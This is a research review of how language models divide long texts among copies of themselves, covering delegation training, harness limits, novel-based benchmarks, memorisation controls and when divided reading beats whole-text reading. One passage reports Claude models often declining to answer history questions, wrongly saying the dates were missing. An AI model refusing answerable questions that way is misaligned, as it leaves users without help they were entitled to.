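Models without special training used these tools badly. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B delegated only occasionally. They sometimes tried to read the entire document in one context despite the stated limit, and sometimes passed the original question unchanged to a copy. Claude Opus 4.6 did assign ranges of the document to copies, but it started so many copies that a test of 100 questions used up $300, and it still overcounted. These observations are informal and unscored, but they suggest that even a strong model may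 not divide a reading task well when asked.

Sandlund therefore trained the Qwen model to imitate worked demonstrations on documents of 4,000 to 14,000 tokens. The demonstrations mainly use two ways of dividing a text:

- **In a tree**, a model splits its range in half and gives each half to a copy. The copies do the same until the pieces are small enough to read, and the results are merged on the way back up. This suits counting, and the copies can work at the same time.
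- **In a sequence**, a copy reads the next slice, updates a running record, and hands the record and the rest of the document to a new copy. This suits questions in which order matters, such as the final value of a variable that changes many times.

One training question is how many sections of a document contain more sentences with a proper noun than without. The first model has to work out that every copy must report two counts for each section, and has to write instructions that still work after being passed down several levels. Each copy handles the items that begin in its range, and keeps reading 200 tokens at a time until the last of them is complete.

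For a story, a sequence seems more natural, because later workers would know what has happened so far. But each worker must decide what to keep in the record before anyone knows which details will matter. A tree has no running record, but a worker in the middle of the story starts without any background.

### Does the small model match GPT-5.4?

Sandlund reports that the trained model, with 8,000 tokens per copy, is as strong as GPT-5.4 with a million-token window on OOLONG documents longer than 40,000 tokens. OOLONG is a benchmark that asks for totals and comparisons over many short items. The scores, out of 100, are:

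| Document length in tokens | GPT-5.4, whole text | Untrained Qwen, whole text | Trained Qwen, 8,000-token limit | Trained Qwen minus GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.8 | 53.6 | 60.6 | −11.2 |
| 20,000 | 66.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 | −12.6 |
| 40,000 | 60.0 | 38.8 | 53.5 | −6.5 |
| 80,000 | 53.9 | | 56.1 | +2.2 |
| 160,000 | 55.6 | | 46.4 | −9.2 |
| 320,000 | 47.9 | | 47.0 | −0.9 |

At the three longest sizes, the trained model had one narrow lead, one near tie and one clear loss against GPT-5.4. It averaged 49.8 across them, and GPT-5.4 averaged 52.5. Each size had only 30 questions, 10 from each of three types, so the margin of error on that difference is up to 15 points either way, even with all 90 questions combined. The margin is probably somewhat smaller, because some answers earned partial credit and both models presumably answered the same questions. The results fit a real deficit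 of five points for the trained model about as well as they fit equality, and they don't rule out a larger deficit. Ruling out a deficit of more than five points at one length would take about 940 questions, if the two models disagreed on 30% of them.

The small model's result is still impressive, since no copy could hold more than a fortieth of the longest documents. But it came this close partly because GPT-5.4 got worse as the documents grew, falling from 71.8 to 47.9. On the RULER benchmark, GPT-5.4 stayed near 95 at every length, while the trained model fell from 94.9 at 10,000 tokens to 85.8 at 320,000. Strong models read short stories well, so a story experiment would probably produce results more like those on RULER than those on OOLONG.

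The trained model also had some large failures that don't show in its RULER average. In eight of RULER's 13 tasks, the model has to find planted sentences, and the trained model scored 100 on these at every length. On the other five, its average fell from 87 to 63. Its worst result was on a task about the most common words in a long list, where its score fell from 100 to 18. According to Sandlund, the model combined its partial results in a way that lost information.

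The fairest comparison for division is with the same Qwen model reading the whole text. Division scored 7.0 points higher at 10,000 tokens, 1.8 lower at 20,000, and 14.7 higher at 40,000. The comparison stops there because the service Sandlund used capped the model at 64,000 tokens. But only the divided version had extra training. The demonstrations included practice in labelling and counting items, which might also have improved whole-text reading. Testing the trained model on whole documents would have separated the effect of training from the effect of division.

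### Hard limits on calls, reading and time

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) uses a different kind of limit. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model receives in each call and which tools it can use. Pi, one of the harnesses in the study, keeps the text in a file. The model can search the file with ordinary commands or pass parts of it to helpers.

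In an early run, the model in Pi tried to load a whole file into its context window and had no limit on its number of turns. Zhang and colleagues then capped each run at 30 calls for the main model, 100 helpers and 10 calls per helper. Each read by the main model could return at most about 6,000 bytes, or roughly 1,000 English words, and there were also time limits. A run that reached a cap scored zero.

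The prompt stated the 30-call limit and the penalty for reaching it. Even so, 54% of test runs on the LongBench-Pro benchmark reached the limit and scored zero, until the team explained how to read the file, named the available helpers and added a warning for the last six calls. Another benchmark asks for the best answer in a 573,000-byte list. Without the extra instructions, runs on that benchmark had read only about 20% of the list when their calls ran out. At one read per call, 30 calls could cover at most 31% of the list, so the main model had to delegate or fail. Without the extra instructions, the scores would have mostly measured whether the model recognized that it had to delegate.

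Training also made a big difference in a harness called RLM (Recursive Language Model), where the text is a variable in a Python session and the model writes code that searches it and sends pieces to new model calls. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B in this harness on eight difficult benchmarks, before and after training on about 9,500 demonstrations. This time, a model that reached the cap of 40 turns could still submit an answer.

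| Measure | Before training | After training on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one delegated call | 43.2% | 97.4% |
| Runs that reached the turn cap | 32.9% | 1.1% |
| Average turns | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| Average score | 46.1 | 58.5 |

The training tasks were synthetic, but Claude Opus 5.5 designed them after seeing separate examples from the same benchmarks. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to divide particular kinds of task, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds. Reinforcement learning on six short tasks that matched the benchmarks less closely raised the average only to 48.5 and barely changed the share of runs in which the model delegated.

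On ExpertLongBench, one of the eight benchmarks, the inputs average about 31,000 tokens, so the model could also read them whole. Before training, it scored 58.2 reading the whole text and 53.1 in the harness. After training, it scored 71.2 in the harness. The harness therefore appears to lower the score by five points or raise it by 13, depending on whether the model using it was trained. As with Sandlund, the main results don't include the trained model reading the whole text, so some of the 13 points may be unrelated to dividing the task.

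A model may also score higher in a harness without delegating. On LongReason, a benchmark of 794 questions with about 118,000 tokens of text each, reinforcement learning raised a different Qwen model's score in the RLM harness from 44.6 to 74.9. After training, the model delegated almost no work to other calls and apparently used its own code to find the relevant text.

### Finding out why a limited model does badly

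Suppose a model answers 90% of story questions correctly when it reads each story whole, and 70% when each call can read at most 1,000 tokens. Before looking for an explanation in the stories, the researcher should count the runs that stopped because they hit a cap. It is also worth repeating the test in the same software with the limit raised to 8,000 tokens, so that one call can read a whole story. If accuracy stays well below 90%, part of the loss comes from the tools or the prompt.

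If accuracy returns to 90%, the model may have divided the task badly. It might have cut the story in the middle of a scene, asked the workers for the wrong information, or thrown away too much when it combined their reports, as Sandlund's model did with the common words. To test this, the researcher can replace the model's plan with one a person wrote and keep the workers, the limit and the report length the same. An improvement would show that the original plan had lowered accuracy.

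The model may plan badly because it lacks practice. The control is to train it on demonstrations with other stories, or at least put a few worked examples in the prompt, and repeat the test under the same limit. The trained model should also be tested with whole stories, to show whether it has become better at dividing the task or just at answering questions about stories. Practice on one task may not help with another. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model in the RLM harness only on questions about paths through a graph, its score on those questions rose from 30 to 96, but its score on OOLONG stayed at 32.

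The remaining possibility is that the question can't be divided at this limit. To test this, someone who has read the whole story can write the best possible report on each section, using only what the section contains and keeping to the permitted length. If the coordinating call still gets the answer wrong, even ideal reports of that length may not be enough for it. A person should then try to answer from the same reports, in case the model missed information in them.

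A correct answer from these reports doesn't prove that ordinary workers' reports would have led to one, because the person who wrote these knew which details would matter. So a second person, who has seen only one section and the question, should write reports as well. In a mystery, the first set might mention an unlocked window that the second set leaves out. The question can then be divided only if the second set gives the coordinating call enough information to generate a follow-up question about the window.

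## Choosing novel-length texts with answers that can be trusted

A limit ratio of 40 gives each worker one short paragraph of a short story, but about 3,200 tokens, or several pages, of a 127,000-token novel. A researcher can therefore divide a novel among dozens of workers who can each still follow what is happening. Researchers in 2021 faced a real limit, but researchers now have to impose one even with novels, because a novel of that length takes up between 13% and 18% of a million-token window, depending on how the model divides text into tokens.

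Reliable answers are also harder to get. Anyone who checks an answer has to know the whole book, and models have often learned a lot about well-known novels in training. A question about a very long text may still depend on a single paragraph.

### What a trusted answer costs

QuALITY used at least five readers per text and cost $9.10 per question, or about $160 per text. At the same cost per token, a 127,000-token novel with 18 questions would cost almost $4,000, or about $220 per question. That estimate is probably too high, because writing a question shouldn't take 25 times as long for a novel. Five people would need 33 hours in total to read the novel's 98,600 words at 250 words a minute. At $18 to $30 an hour, the reading alone would cost $33 to $55 per question.

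QuALITY's test for hard questions wouldn't work well for novels either. In 45 seconds a person can skim a fair part of a story but almost none of a novel, so nearly every question would count as hard unless a word search found the answer.

Researchers who work with novels have mostly avoided paying people to read them. For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) had people write questions from Wikipedia plot summaries. Their dataset has 46,765 questions on 1,567 books and film scripts. The stories average about 61,000 tokens and the summaries about 660, so the question writers read roughly 1% as much text as the model must.

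For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 freelancers and five volunteers to name novels they had already read, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024, and to write pairs of claims about each, one true and one false. The dataset, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books with a mean length of 127,324 tokens. Writers produced 6 to 10 pairs an hour, and the total cost was $3,330, or $3.33 per pair. That is about a third of the price of a QuALITY question, for texts 25 times as long.

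*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also relied on people who knew the books. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 generated backstories for 40 characters in 13 novels, including *Rebecca* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Four annotators, who had read their books several times, decided whether each backstory was consistent with the novel. They spent about 10 minutes on each of the 795 items, or around 130 hours in total.

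*NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write its questions, so no one had to read the books. Its 4,000 questions cover 83 public-domain novels, and the model being tested gets an excerpt of 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens. The software picks a paragraph that contains a keyword (an important character, place or object), and GPT-4o writes a question about it. The software then adds another paragraph that contains the same keyword and a related one, and GPT-4o rewrites the question so that it requires both paragraphs. This continues for up to four paragraphs.

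Questions written by models are cheap to produce, but they may be easier to answer. *CLIPPER* (2025), which tested models on 1,000 pairs of synthetic claims about 53 books, describes NoCha's reader-written claims as much harder to verify.

### Scoring claims in pairs

A true-or-false question is easy to guess, so NoCha scores claims in pairs, one true and one false. The model gets the book and one claim at a time, and it earns credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Random guessing gets half the claims right on average, but only a quarter of the pairs. Always answering "true" also gets half the claims right, but no pairs.

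Suppose a model knows the answer for a share *k* of the pairs and flips a coin for the others. Its scores are then

Claims correct = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2

Pairs correct = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

| How the claims are answered | Claims correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50% | 25% |
| Always "true" | 50% | 0% |
| Knows 60% of pairs, guesses the rest | 80% | 70% |
| Knows 90% of pairs, guesses the rest | 95% | 92.5% |

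GPT-4o had the best score when NoCha came out, with 55.8% of pairs right. Under these assumptions, it knew the answer for about 41% of the pairs. Scoring each claim separately would have raised its score to about 71% for the same answers.

All the open-weight models scored below 25%, and the worst scored 3.9%, probably because they often gave both claims in a pair the same answer. If each claim had counted separately, these models might have looked no worse than random guessing.

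The human score also has to be converted, because it is a percentage of claims and the models' scores are percentages of pairs. Karpinska and colleagues had new readers check 152 claims from six of the books, and the readers agreed with the answer key on 148 of them (97.4%). If the 152 claims formed 76 complete pairs, the four disagreements were in two to four pairs, so the human score for pairs is between 94.7% and 97.4%. The difference didn't matter when the best model scored 55.8%, but it would matter for a model that scored 93%.

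### How reliable the answer keys are

NoCha has the best evidence of agreement of the four datasets, though it comes from only one new reader per book. Two of the researchers also reviewed every pair and resolved unclear cases with the writers. Because both claims in a pair are about the same event, a reviewer can compare them and notice if the difference is a matter of opinion.

PRELUDE's answers are less certain. Three people who had not worked on the labels judged 100 backstories from books they knew, and were right 82% of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the mistakes to tiredness and faulty memory, so a careful reader with the book open might do better. But some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. Two of their examples are about Faria, the imprisoned priest in *The Count of Monte Cristo*. In one he studies an ancient Indian medical text in Goa, and in the other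 he enters the University of Bologna at the age of 12. According to the annotators, the novel never shows the skills or studies either backstory describes. They labelled the Goa story a contradiction, partly because Faria never displays medical knowledge, and the Bologna story consistent, because he is a learned man. Both labels are defensible, but I doubt every careful reader would choose them.

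For NovelHopQA, ten students rated how well each question and answer matched the source paragraphs. The average rating was about 6.6 out of 7, and the students agreed with the stated number of reasoning steps about 95% of the time. These ratings don't measure how many questions a person would get right after reading the excerpt, or show whether another chapter supports a different answer. If a GPT-4o-generated question is about where a character keeps a letter, and the character moves it 50 pages later, someone who sees only the source paragraphs can't tell that the question has two answers.

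NarrativeQA has a similar weakness. A second person judged whether each question was answerable and wrote another answer, but that person also worked from the summary. The summary might describe a different version of the story or include a detail that the book lacks. An and colleagues corrected some of these questions for their own benchmark and found cases where the main character in the question never appears in the text.

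### What models know without the book

Long novels in the public domain are convenient because anyone may copy them, but models' training data probably includes them, along with summaries, reviews and student essays about them. Benchmark designers have tried to hide the source by changing names, as in ∞Bench, a set of long-text tasks that renames the novels' main characters. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from these altered novels, it identified the originals and the changed names.

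A well-known novel can be recognisable even after its characters are renamed. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia) reproduces an example from ∞Bench in which the characters are called Bronwyn, but they spend the summer in the Hebrides, where a six-year-old boy longs to visit a lighthouse and his father says the weather will be bad. Anyone who knows Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* would recognise it from that description.

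PRELUDE relies instead on new backstories, which can't be in the training data. However, a model can still judge them using what it has memorised of the novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best score on the full dataset, 65.1, without any text from the book. With 40 retrieved passages, about 20,000 tokens in total, it scored only 60.7. These scores are averages of F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and random answers would get about 50.

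The best model score on PRELUDE is a question-only baseline. Yu and colleagues emphasise that people outperform models by more than 15 points, but none of the methods they compared gave a model the whole book. On the 100 items that people also answered, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 68.7% of the time from memory, and people who knew the books were right 82% of the time. These results don't show how much of that gap would close if the model could read the whole book.

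The models' explanations were worse than their answers. When Yu and colleagues also required correct reasoning, Gemini's accuracy without the book fell to 43%, while people's fell only to 79%. More than a third of Gemini's correct answers therefore had a faulty explanation. Karpinska and colleagues found that models often gave inaccurate explanations for claims they had labelled correctly. These faulty explanations matter more than the accuracy to a supervisor who wants to check the steps of an answer.

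NoCha's use of recent books protected it well against memorisation in 2024, but that protection weakens with every new model, since a novel from 2023 could easily be in the training data by now, along with hundreds of reviews. The team kept most of the dataset private and promised to add new books. A researcher who uses the existing books should still run a baseline for each model that gives it the questions without the text, as *SagaScale (2026)*, a benchmark built from full-length novels, does. If a model scores well above 25% of pairs on NoCha without the book, it would mean that the model is using what it learned about the novel in training or can tell which claims sound plausible.

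### How much of the book an answer depends on

Karpinska and colleagues had annotators judge how much of the book was needed to check 121 of the pairs. The annotators judged that 12.4% needed one or two sentences, 39.7% needed a single longer passage, and 47.9% needed the whole book. A single worker could therefore check about half of these pairs if it happened to get the right passage. On average, the models got 59.8% of the pairs that needed only one or two sentences right, and 41.6% of those that needed the whole book.

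The pairs that need the whole book are the most useful for testing decomposition. One is about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*, in which an expert, Nusis, examines a "reagents key" from a wooden chest. The true claim is that she can't work out what kind of portal it opens, despite her skills, and the false claim is that she can. She can't because the object is actually a cure for a poison. A worker who reads the scene with Nusis may report that an expert is studying a key, and a worker who reads the later revelation may not know that it matters. Someone has to connect the two reports, as with the "kids" in Ought's film review.

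NovelHopQA is easier to divide into subtasks than one would expect from its four-step questions. Gupta and colleagues gave seven models only the source paragraphs for each question and discarded every question that any model got wrong, so a single call with at most four paragraphs can answer any remaining question. On the longest excerpts, o1 still missed about 21% of the four-step questions. Apart from some random variation, these errors must come from the other 128,000 tokens of text.

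A decomposed method could thus improve a lot on NovelHopQA just by finding the right paragraphs. It can then give all four to one worker, so the dataset mainly tests search. To test whether workers can combine partial findings, the researcher would have to split the paragraphs among separate workers and limit what they report.

PRELUDE's evidence is harder to locate. Yu and colleagues say that 88% of the items require evidence from several parts of the novel. That figure appears to cover every backstory except the 94 that a single detail contradicts, since the other 701 make up 88% of the dataset. Of those 701, 434 are consistent with the book. Confirming consistency requires checking the whole novel, but that work divides easily. Each worker can look for contradictions in one section, and the backstory is consistent if nobody finds any. The 267 contradictions that involve the wider plot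 or style are a better test, because each section may seem consistent with the backstory when a worker reads it alone.

Writing questions from a summary was meant to produce questions about the whole story, but it only sometimes does. For example, one NarrativeQA question about *Ghostbusters II* is how Oscar is related to Dana. He is her son, which is clear from a few lines of the script where a man makes faces at the baby and tells Dana that she has a good-looking kid.

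Questions written from summaries may also favour decompositions in which each worker summarises a section and a coordinating call reads the summaries, because those summaries will resemble the text that the question writer had. Such a method could do well on NarrativeQA and badly on NoCha, where a small detail can decide the answer.

### Controls that separate reading from remembering

Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) used no human answer keys in *Too Long, Didn't Model*. In the published version, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) explain that the cost of annotating long texts had kept earlier benchmarks small. They tested seven models on 40 public-domain novels, ten in each of four length groups from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. Each model had to summarise each chapter, state where every character was last seen, and estimate how much time passes in the story, sometimes for the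 whole novel and sometimes for only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the chapters.

They then changed the text in several ways. Each change tests a different explanation for a model's score.

| What the model received | What happened | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the title and author | Summary scores fell by about a third and location scores almost to zero, but time estimates were as good as before | The model answers from memory |
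| The chapters in random order | Summaries and locations got worse when the task covered a small part of the novel, with no consistent effect on time estimates | The model picks up facts without following the order of events |
| Only the chapters the task was about | Scores rose, most of all for short parts of long novels | The model can do the task, but the rest of the text gets in the way |
| One chapter per message | Little consistent effect | The model can't tell where chapters begin and end |

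The time estimates show how useful the first control is. If a model does equally well with only a title, the task can't be used to tell whether it read the book, however long the book is. The summary results are harder to interpret. Without the text, the score fell by a third, so the text helped, but two thirds of the score remained. Some of that remainder may come from memory and some from the similarity between any two plot summaries, since summaries paired at random scored about 0.25 out of 1.

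The shuffled chapters are harder to interpret. A model that has to summarise the first quarter of a shuffled novel may understand every chapter and still not know which ones belong in that quarter. Shuffling would be a clearer test with a question about a particular event. If accuracy stays the same, the question doesn't depend on order, and a researcher who wants to know whether workers can keep track of a plot needs a different question.

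Cutting the text to the relevant part is probably the most useful control for decomposition, because it shows how much perfect selection could add.

Hamilton and colleagues had a model answer questions about a novel chapter by chapter, used software to combine those answers, and compared the results with the same model's answers about the whole novel. The average chapter is about 3,700 tokens long, shorter than a typical QuALITY story. This method measures whether a model is consistent, but a model that makes the same mistake both times gets a perfect score. It also can't show whether decomposition is better than whole-text reading, because it treats the combined chapter answers as correct.

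The paper concludes that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, but the scores are more mixed. GPT-4.1's summaries scored 0.80 for the shortest novels and 0.82 for the longest, and Llama 4 Scout's also held steady, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 0.75 to 0.30. On character locations, every model scored 0.25 or less even for short novels. All seven models date from early 2025, so the exact lengths at which they failed are out of date, but the controls are still useful.

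### How close models are to the ceiling on novels

There seem to be no newer published results for the full NoCha or PRELUDE datasets, and none for GPT-6 Astra or the current Claude models on any of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Text length in tokens | Items | Human accuracy | Best model at release | Latest score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | About 61,000 on average, up to 430,000 | 46,765 questions | Not measured as accuracy | Full stories were beyond standard models in 2017 | None for a current frontier model |
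| NoCha | 127,000 on average, from 49,000 to 336,000 | 1,001 pairs | 97.4% of claims | 55.8% of pairs (GPT-4o) | None for the full dataset |
| NovelHopQA | Excerpts of 64,000 to 128,000 | 4,000 questions | Not measured | 92.5% on the easiest questions, 78.8% on the hardest (o1) | 75.8% with whole books (GLM-5.3) |
| PRELUDE | 13 whole novels | 795 backstories | 82% on 100 items | 65.1 F1 without the book (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | None |

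NarrativeQA originally used measures of word overlap with reference answers, which can't be compared with the percentages in the other rows.

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report the only 2026 scores in *MEMENTO*. They tested two models on NovelHopQA and three other sets of questions about books, with whole books in the models' context windows. A language model graded the free-form answers.

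| Questions | GLM-5.3, whole book | GPT-5.5, whole book |
|---|---|---|
| LiteraryQA | 76.6% | 51.0% |
| NovelHopQA | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| NovelQA | 71.9% | 67.0% |
| SagaScale (37 questions) | 75.7% | 51.4% |

The GPT-5.5 scores are suspiciously low, so there may be less room for improvement than there appears to be. On NovelHopQA's longest excerpts, the much older GPT-4o had scored between 75% and 87%, and GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to be a worse reader. Differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues used whole books instead of the excerpts Gupta and colleagues used, and they used a different grader with different instructions. They also gave GPT-5.5 a window of 232,000 tokens, which is too short for some of the books, and tested it on at most 100 questions per dataset. With 100 questions, the margin of error alone is about 10 points either way.

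GLM-5.3's scores are more believable, but they don't show how much models could still improve. Without a human accuracy figure for these questions, we can't tell whether a model that scores 76% is really getting about a quarter of them wrong or is close to the highest score a flawed answer key allows. As with QuALITY, checking a sample of the model's errors against the books would help settle this.

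In Mai and Attia's multiple-choice test, however, GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025) correctly answered 97 of 100 ∞Bench questions about novels, with up to about 128,000 words of text. That score is higher than any published for QuALITY, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 reads novels that well, because the test had only 100 questions and the novels were recognisable.

Yu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models had largely solved NoCha's public sample. This is only indirect evidence of how well they do on the private pairs, because the public sample consists of classic books, which models are likely to remember. Still, it would be surprising if a current frontier model scored anywhere near 55.8%.

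So models' scores on multiple-choice questions about novels are probably approaching the maximum, as they did for short stories. Nobody seems to have published results that show whether the same is true for claims that need evidence from a whole book. A researcher who wants to use novels because they are hard should first test the intended model on the intended books. If it gets 95% of the pairs right in a single call, decomposition has no more room to raise accuracy than it had with short stories.

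### A checklist for choosing a text

- **Length relative to the window.** Decide how much a worker should read, then multiply by the limit ratio. Workers with 3,000 tokens and a ratio of 40 need a text of 120,000 tokens. The text also has to fit in the tested model's context window with room for reasoning and an answer, or there will be no whole-text score to compare with.
- **Spread of evidence.** Have someone who knows the book mark the passages that each question requires. If they all fit within one worker's limit, the question tests search, and its results should be reported separately. With NoCha, this could leave about half of the pairs for testing combination.
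- **Publication date.** Choose books that came out after the training data of every model in the experiment ends. If that isn't possible, run the question-only baseline for each model and drop the books that it remembers well.
- **Human agreement.** Ask a reader who didn't write the questions to answer them with the whole book available, and score people and models in the same unit. NoCha's check of 152 claims is about the minimum. With four disagreements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%.
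- **Number of books.** The correction for questions that share a story applies to books too. With a correlation of 0.05, NoCha's 1,001 pairs carry as much information as about 590 independent ones. PRELUDE has 795 items but only 13 books, so its items are worth about 200.

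## Testing whether decomposition beats reading a long text whole

GPT-4o lost accuracy on QuALITY with every method that gave it less than the whole story, but those stories averaged only 5,800 tokens. With a very long text, a model might lose more accuracy by reading everything in one call than by reading it in parts. A researcher can test this by having the same model answer the same questions both ways at several text lengths. At the shortest lengths, reading the whole text is usually at least as accurate. If its accuracy falls faster as the text grows, reading in parts can overtake it. The length at which this happens, the crossing point, is how long a text must be before decomposition helps that model with that kind of question.

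Comparing short novels with long ones would confuse the effect of length with the effect of difficulty, because the questions differ too. A better test keeps the question the same, starts with only the chapters that contain the evidence for it, and adds the surrounding chapters in steps until the text is the whole book.

Decomposition may also use more compute, because it may go through the text several times. If it uses three times as much as one whole reading, a fair comparison would have the model read the whole text three times and take the majority answer.

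### Why accuracy falls inside the context window

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on tasks that stayed equally hard while the input grew. In the main experiment, the researchers hid one sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. They kept the question and the sentence the same, but tested eight lengths of surrounding text and 11 positions for the sentence.

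Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence had less similar wording. The models could answer the same questions on short inputs, so the questions weren't too hard. The hidden sentence's position made no notable difference.

Accuracy also fell when the text contained sentences that resembled the answer. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the added sentences gave advice from a professor or a high school classmate. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the effect grew as the text got longer. A novel contains many near matches like these because its characters meet repeatedly in the same places and discuss the same things.

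Models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were shuffled than when the essays were left intact. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a planted sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. They could not explain this result or the general loss of accuracy. Chroma, which ran the study, has a commercial interest in the result because it also works on retrieval software, which is more valuable if models handle long inputs badly.

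In another test, models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations, using either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the models did better with the short version. Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they often declined to answer. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. A decomposed method would usually gain less, because it has to find the relevant parts itself.

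These models date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *PARSER* on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one paragraph. They placed those paragraphs among thousands of others.

| Length in tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 78.1% | 82.0% | 77.3% |
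| 112,000 | 77.3% | 80.5% | 77.3% |
| 448,000 | 73.4% | 77.3% | 53.9% |
| 896,000 | 62.5% | 78.9% | 46.9% |

With maximum reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell only three points between the shortest and longest inputs, well within the margin of error for 128 questions. On a second dataset it fell ten. The small Qwen model's score fell 30 points, but its last two scores also reflect a technique that extends its context window beyond the 262,000 tokens it was built for. Models in 2026 still score lower on longer inputs, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the model, so a crossing point measured with one model may not apply to another.

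### The three losses from dividing a text

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM*, offer a way to work out when division should win. Let *S* be the score of an answer and *ρ* the share of the perfect score that a divided reading keeps. They write it as a product of three shares:

*ρ* = *ρ*(task) × *ρ*(agg) × *ρ*(model)

- ***ρ*(task)** is the score with ideal reports and the best possible combining call, divided by the perfect score. It is low if the answer depends on links between chunks that no permitted report can convey.
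- ***ρ*(agg)** is the score with ideal reports and the actual combining call, divided by the score with ideal reports and the best one. It is low if the actual call combines good reports badly.
- ***ρ*(model)** is the score with the workers' actual reports, divided by the score with ideal reports, using the actual combining call both times. It is low if the workers misread their own chunks.

Most of the terms in the middle cancel, so the product is exactly the final score divided by the perfect score. Taking *L* = −ln *ρ* turns the product into a sum of three losses. A single call that reads the whole text has a loss of its own, *L*(whole), which grows with the length *T*. Division wins when

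*L*(task) + *L*(agg) + *L*(model) < *L*(whole)

A single call that reads the whole text becomes less reliable as the text grows, while workers lose little reliability because each reads only a short chunk. Smaller chunks make the workers more reliable, but they also separate more related passages.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model reading the whole text has a loss of 0.1 × (*T* ÷ 100,000)². It would score 90% at 100,000 tokens and 67% at 200,000. Suppose a divided reading keeps 98% of the score at the task stage, 95% when it combines the reports and 92% in the workers' reading, whatever the length. It would score 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.92, or 86%, for a loss of 0.155. The curves cross where 0.1 × (*T* ÷ 100,000)² = 0.155, at about 124,000 tokens, roughly the length of an average novel in NoCha.

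Now suppose the question is about a character's motive, and ideal reports preserve only 75% of the score. The divided reading scores 66%, and the crossing point moves to about 206,000 tokens. At that length whole-text reading has also fallen to 66%, so neither method is reliable.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a crossing point must exist if the loss from whole-text reading grows faster than linearly with length and the loss from division grows at most linearly. The proof is short because these assumptions contain most of the conclusion, and it doesn't show where the crossing point is. The first assumption also can't hold indefinitely on a multiple-choice test. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so its loss stops growing at about 1.39.

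Over a limited range, though, the loss can grow as they assume. When GPT-4o-mini looked up values in a list of random keys and values, its accuracy fell from 86% at 64,000 tokens to 60% at 128,000. Its loss more than tripled, from 0.15 to 0.51, while the length doubled. GPT-4o got every lookup right at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, so the task had no crossing point for that model in the range they tested.

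### Which tasks gained from chunks

Xu and colleagues then tested splitting the text on six tasks, each with 128,000 tokens of input, using chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table compares reading the whole text with using the best chunk size for each task.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, whole | GPT-4o-mini, chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, whole | Llama 3.1 70B, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
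| Find, say, the third-largest number in a list | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions from ∞Bench (F1) | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Four-option questions from LongBench-v2 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summaries (word overlap with a reference) | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name the hidden speaker in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the number task, which asks for the second-smallest number in a list, each worker must return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, because the two smallest overall could both be there. A separate planning model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote instructions that accounted for this. It did worse with a multiple-choice question about what people plan to wear to a graduation. Its instructions limited each worker to evidence about one of the four options, so a worker could ignore evidence for the right answer in its own chunk.

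The open questions are the most relevant to novels. ∞Bench includes novels with renamed characters, but Xu and colleagues describe the inputs for this task only as English text. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with chunks than with the whole text at six of the seven chunk sizes, so its gain seems reliable. Llama scored 0.56 on the whole text and beat that at only one size, 16,000 tokens. When the researchers let neighbouring chunks of that size overlap by 1,000 tokens, its score fell from 0.63 to 0.54. An overlap should do little harm, so the 0.63 may be partly luck. Picking the best of seven sizes on the test questions also favours splitting the text. A researcher should choose the chunk size on separate questions, and about five documents per size were usually enough to find a good one.

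In the hidden-speaker task, a model reads a long script with one character's name masked and has to identify that character from how the others talk to them. Llama scored 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens and 0.17 with chunks of 64,000, which fits the idea that small chunks destroy the links between scenes. But it scored only 0.18 on the whole script, so it could barely do the task with or without chunking.

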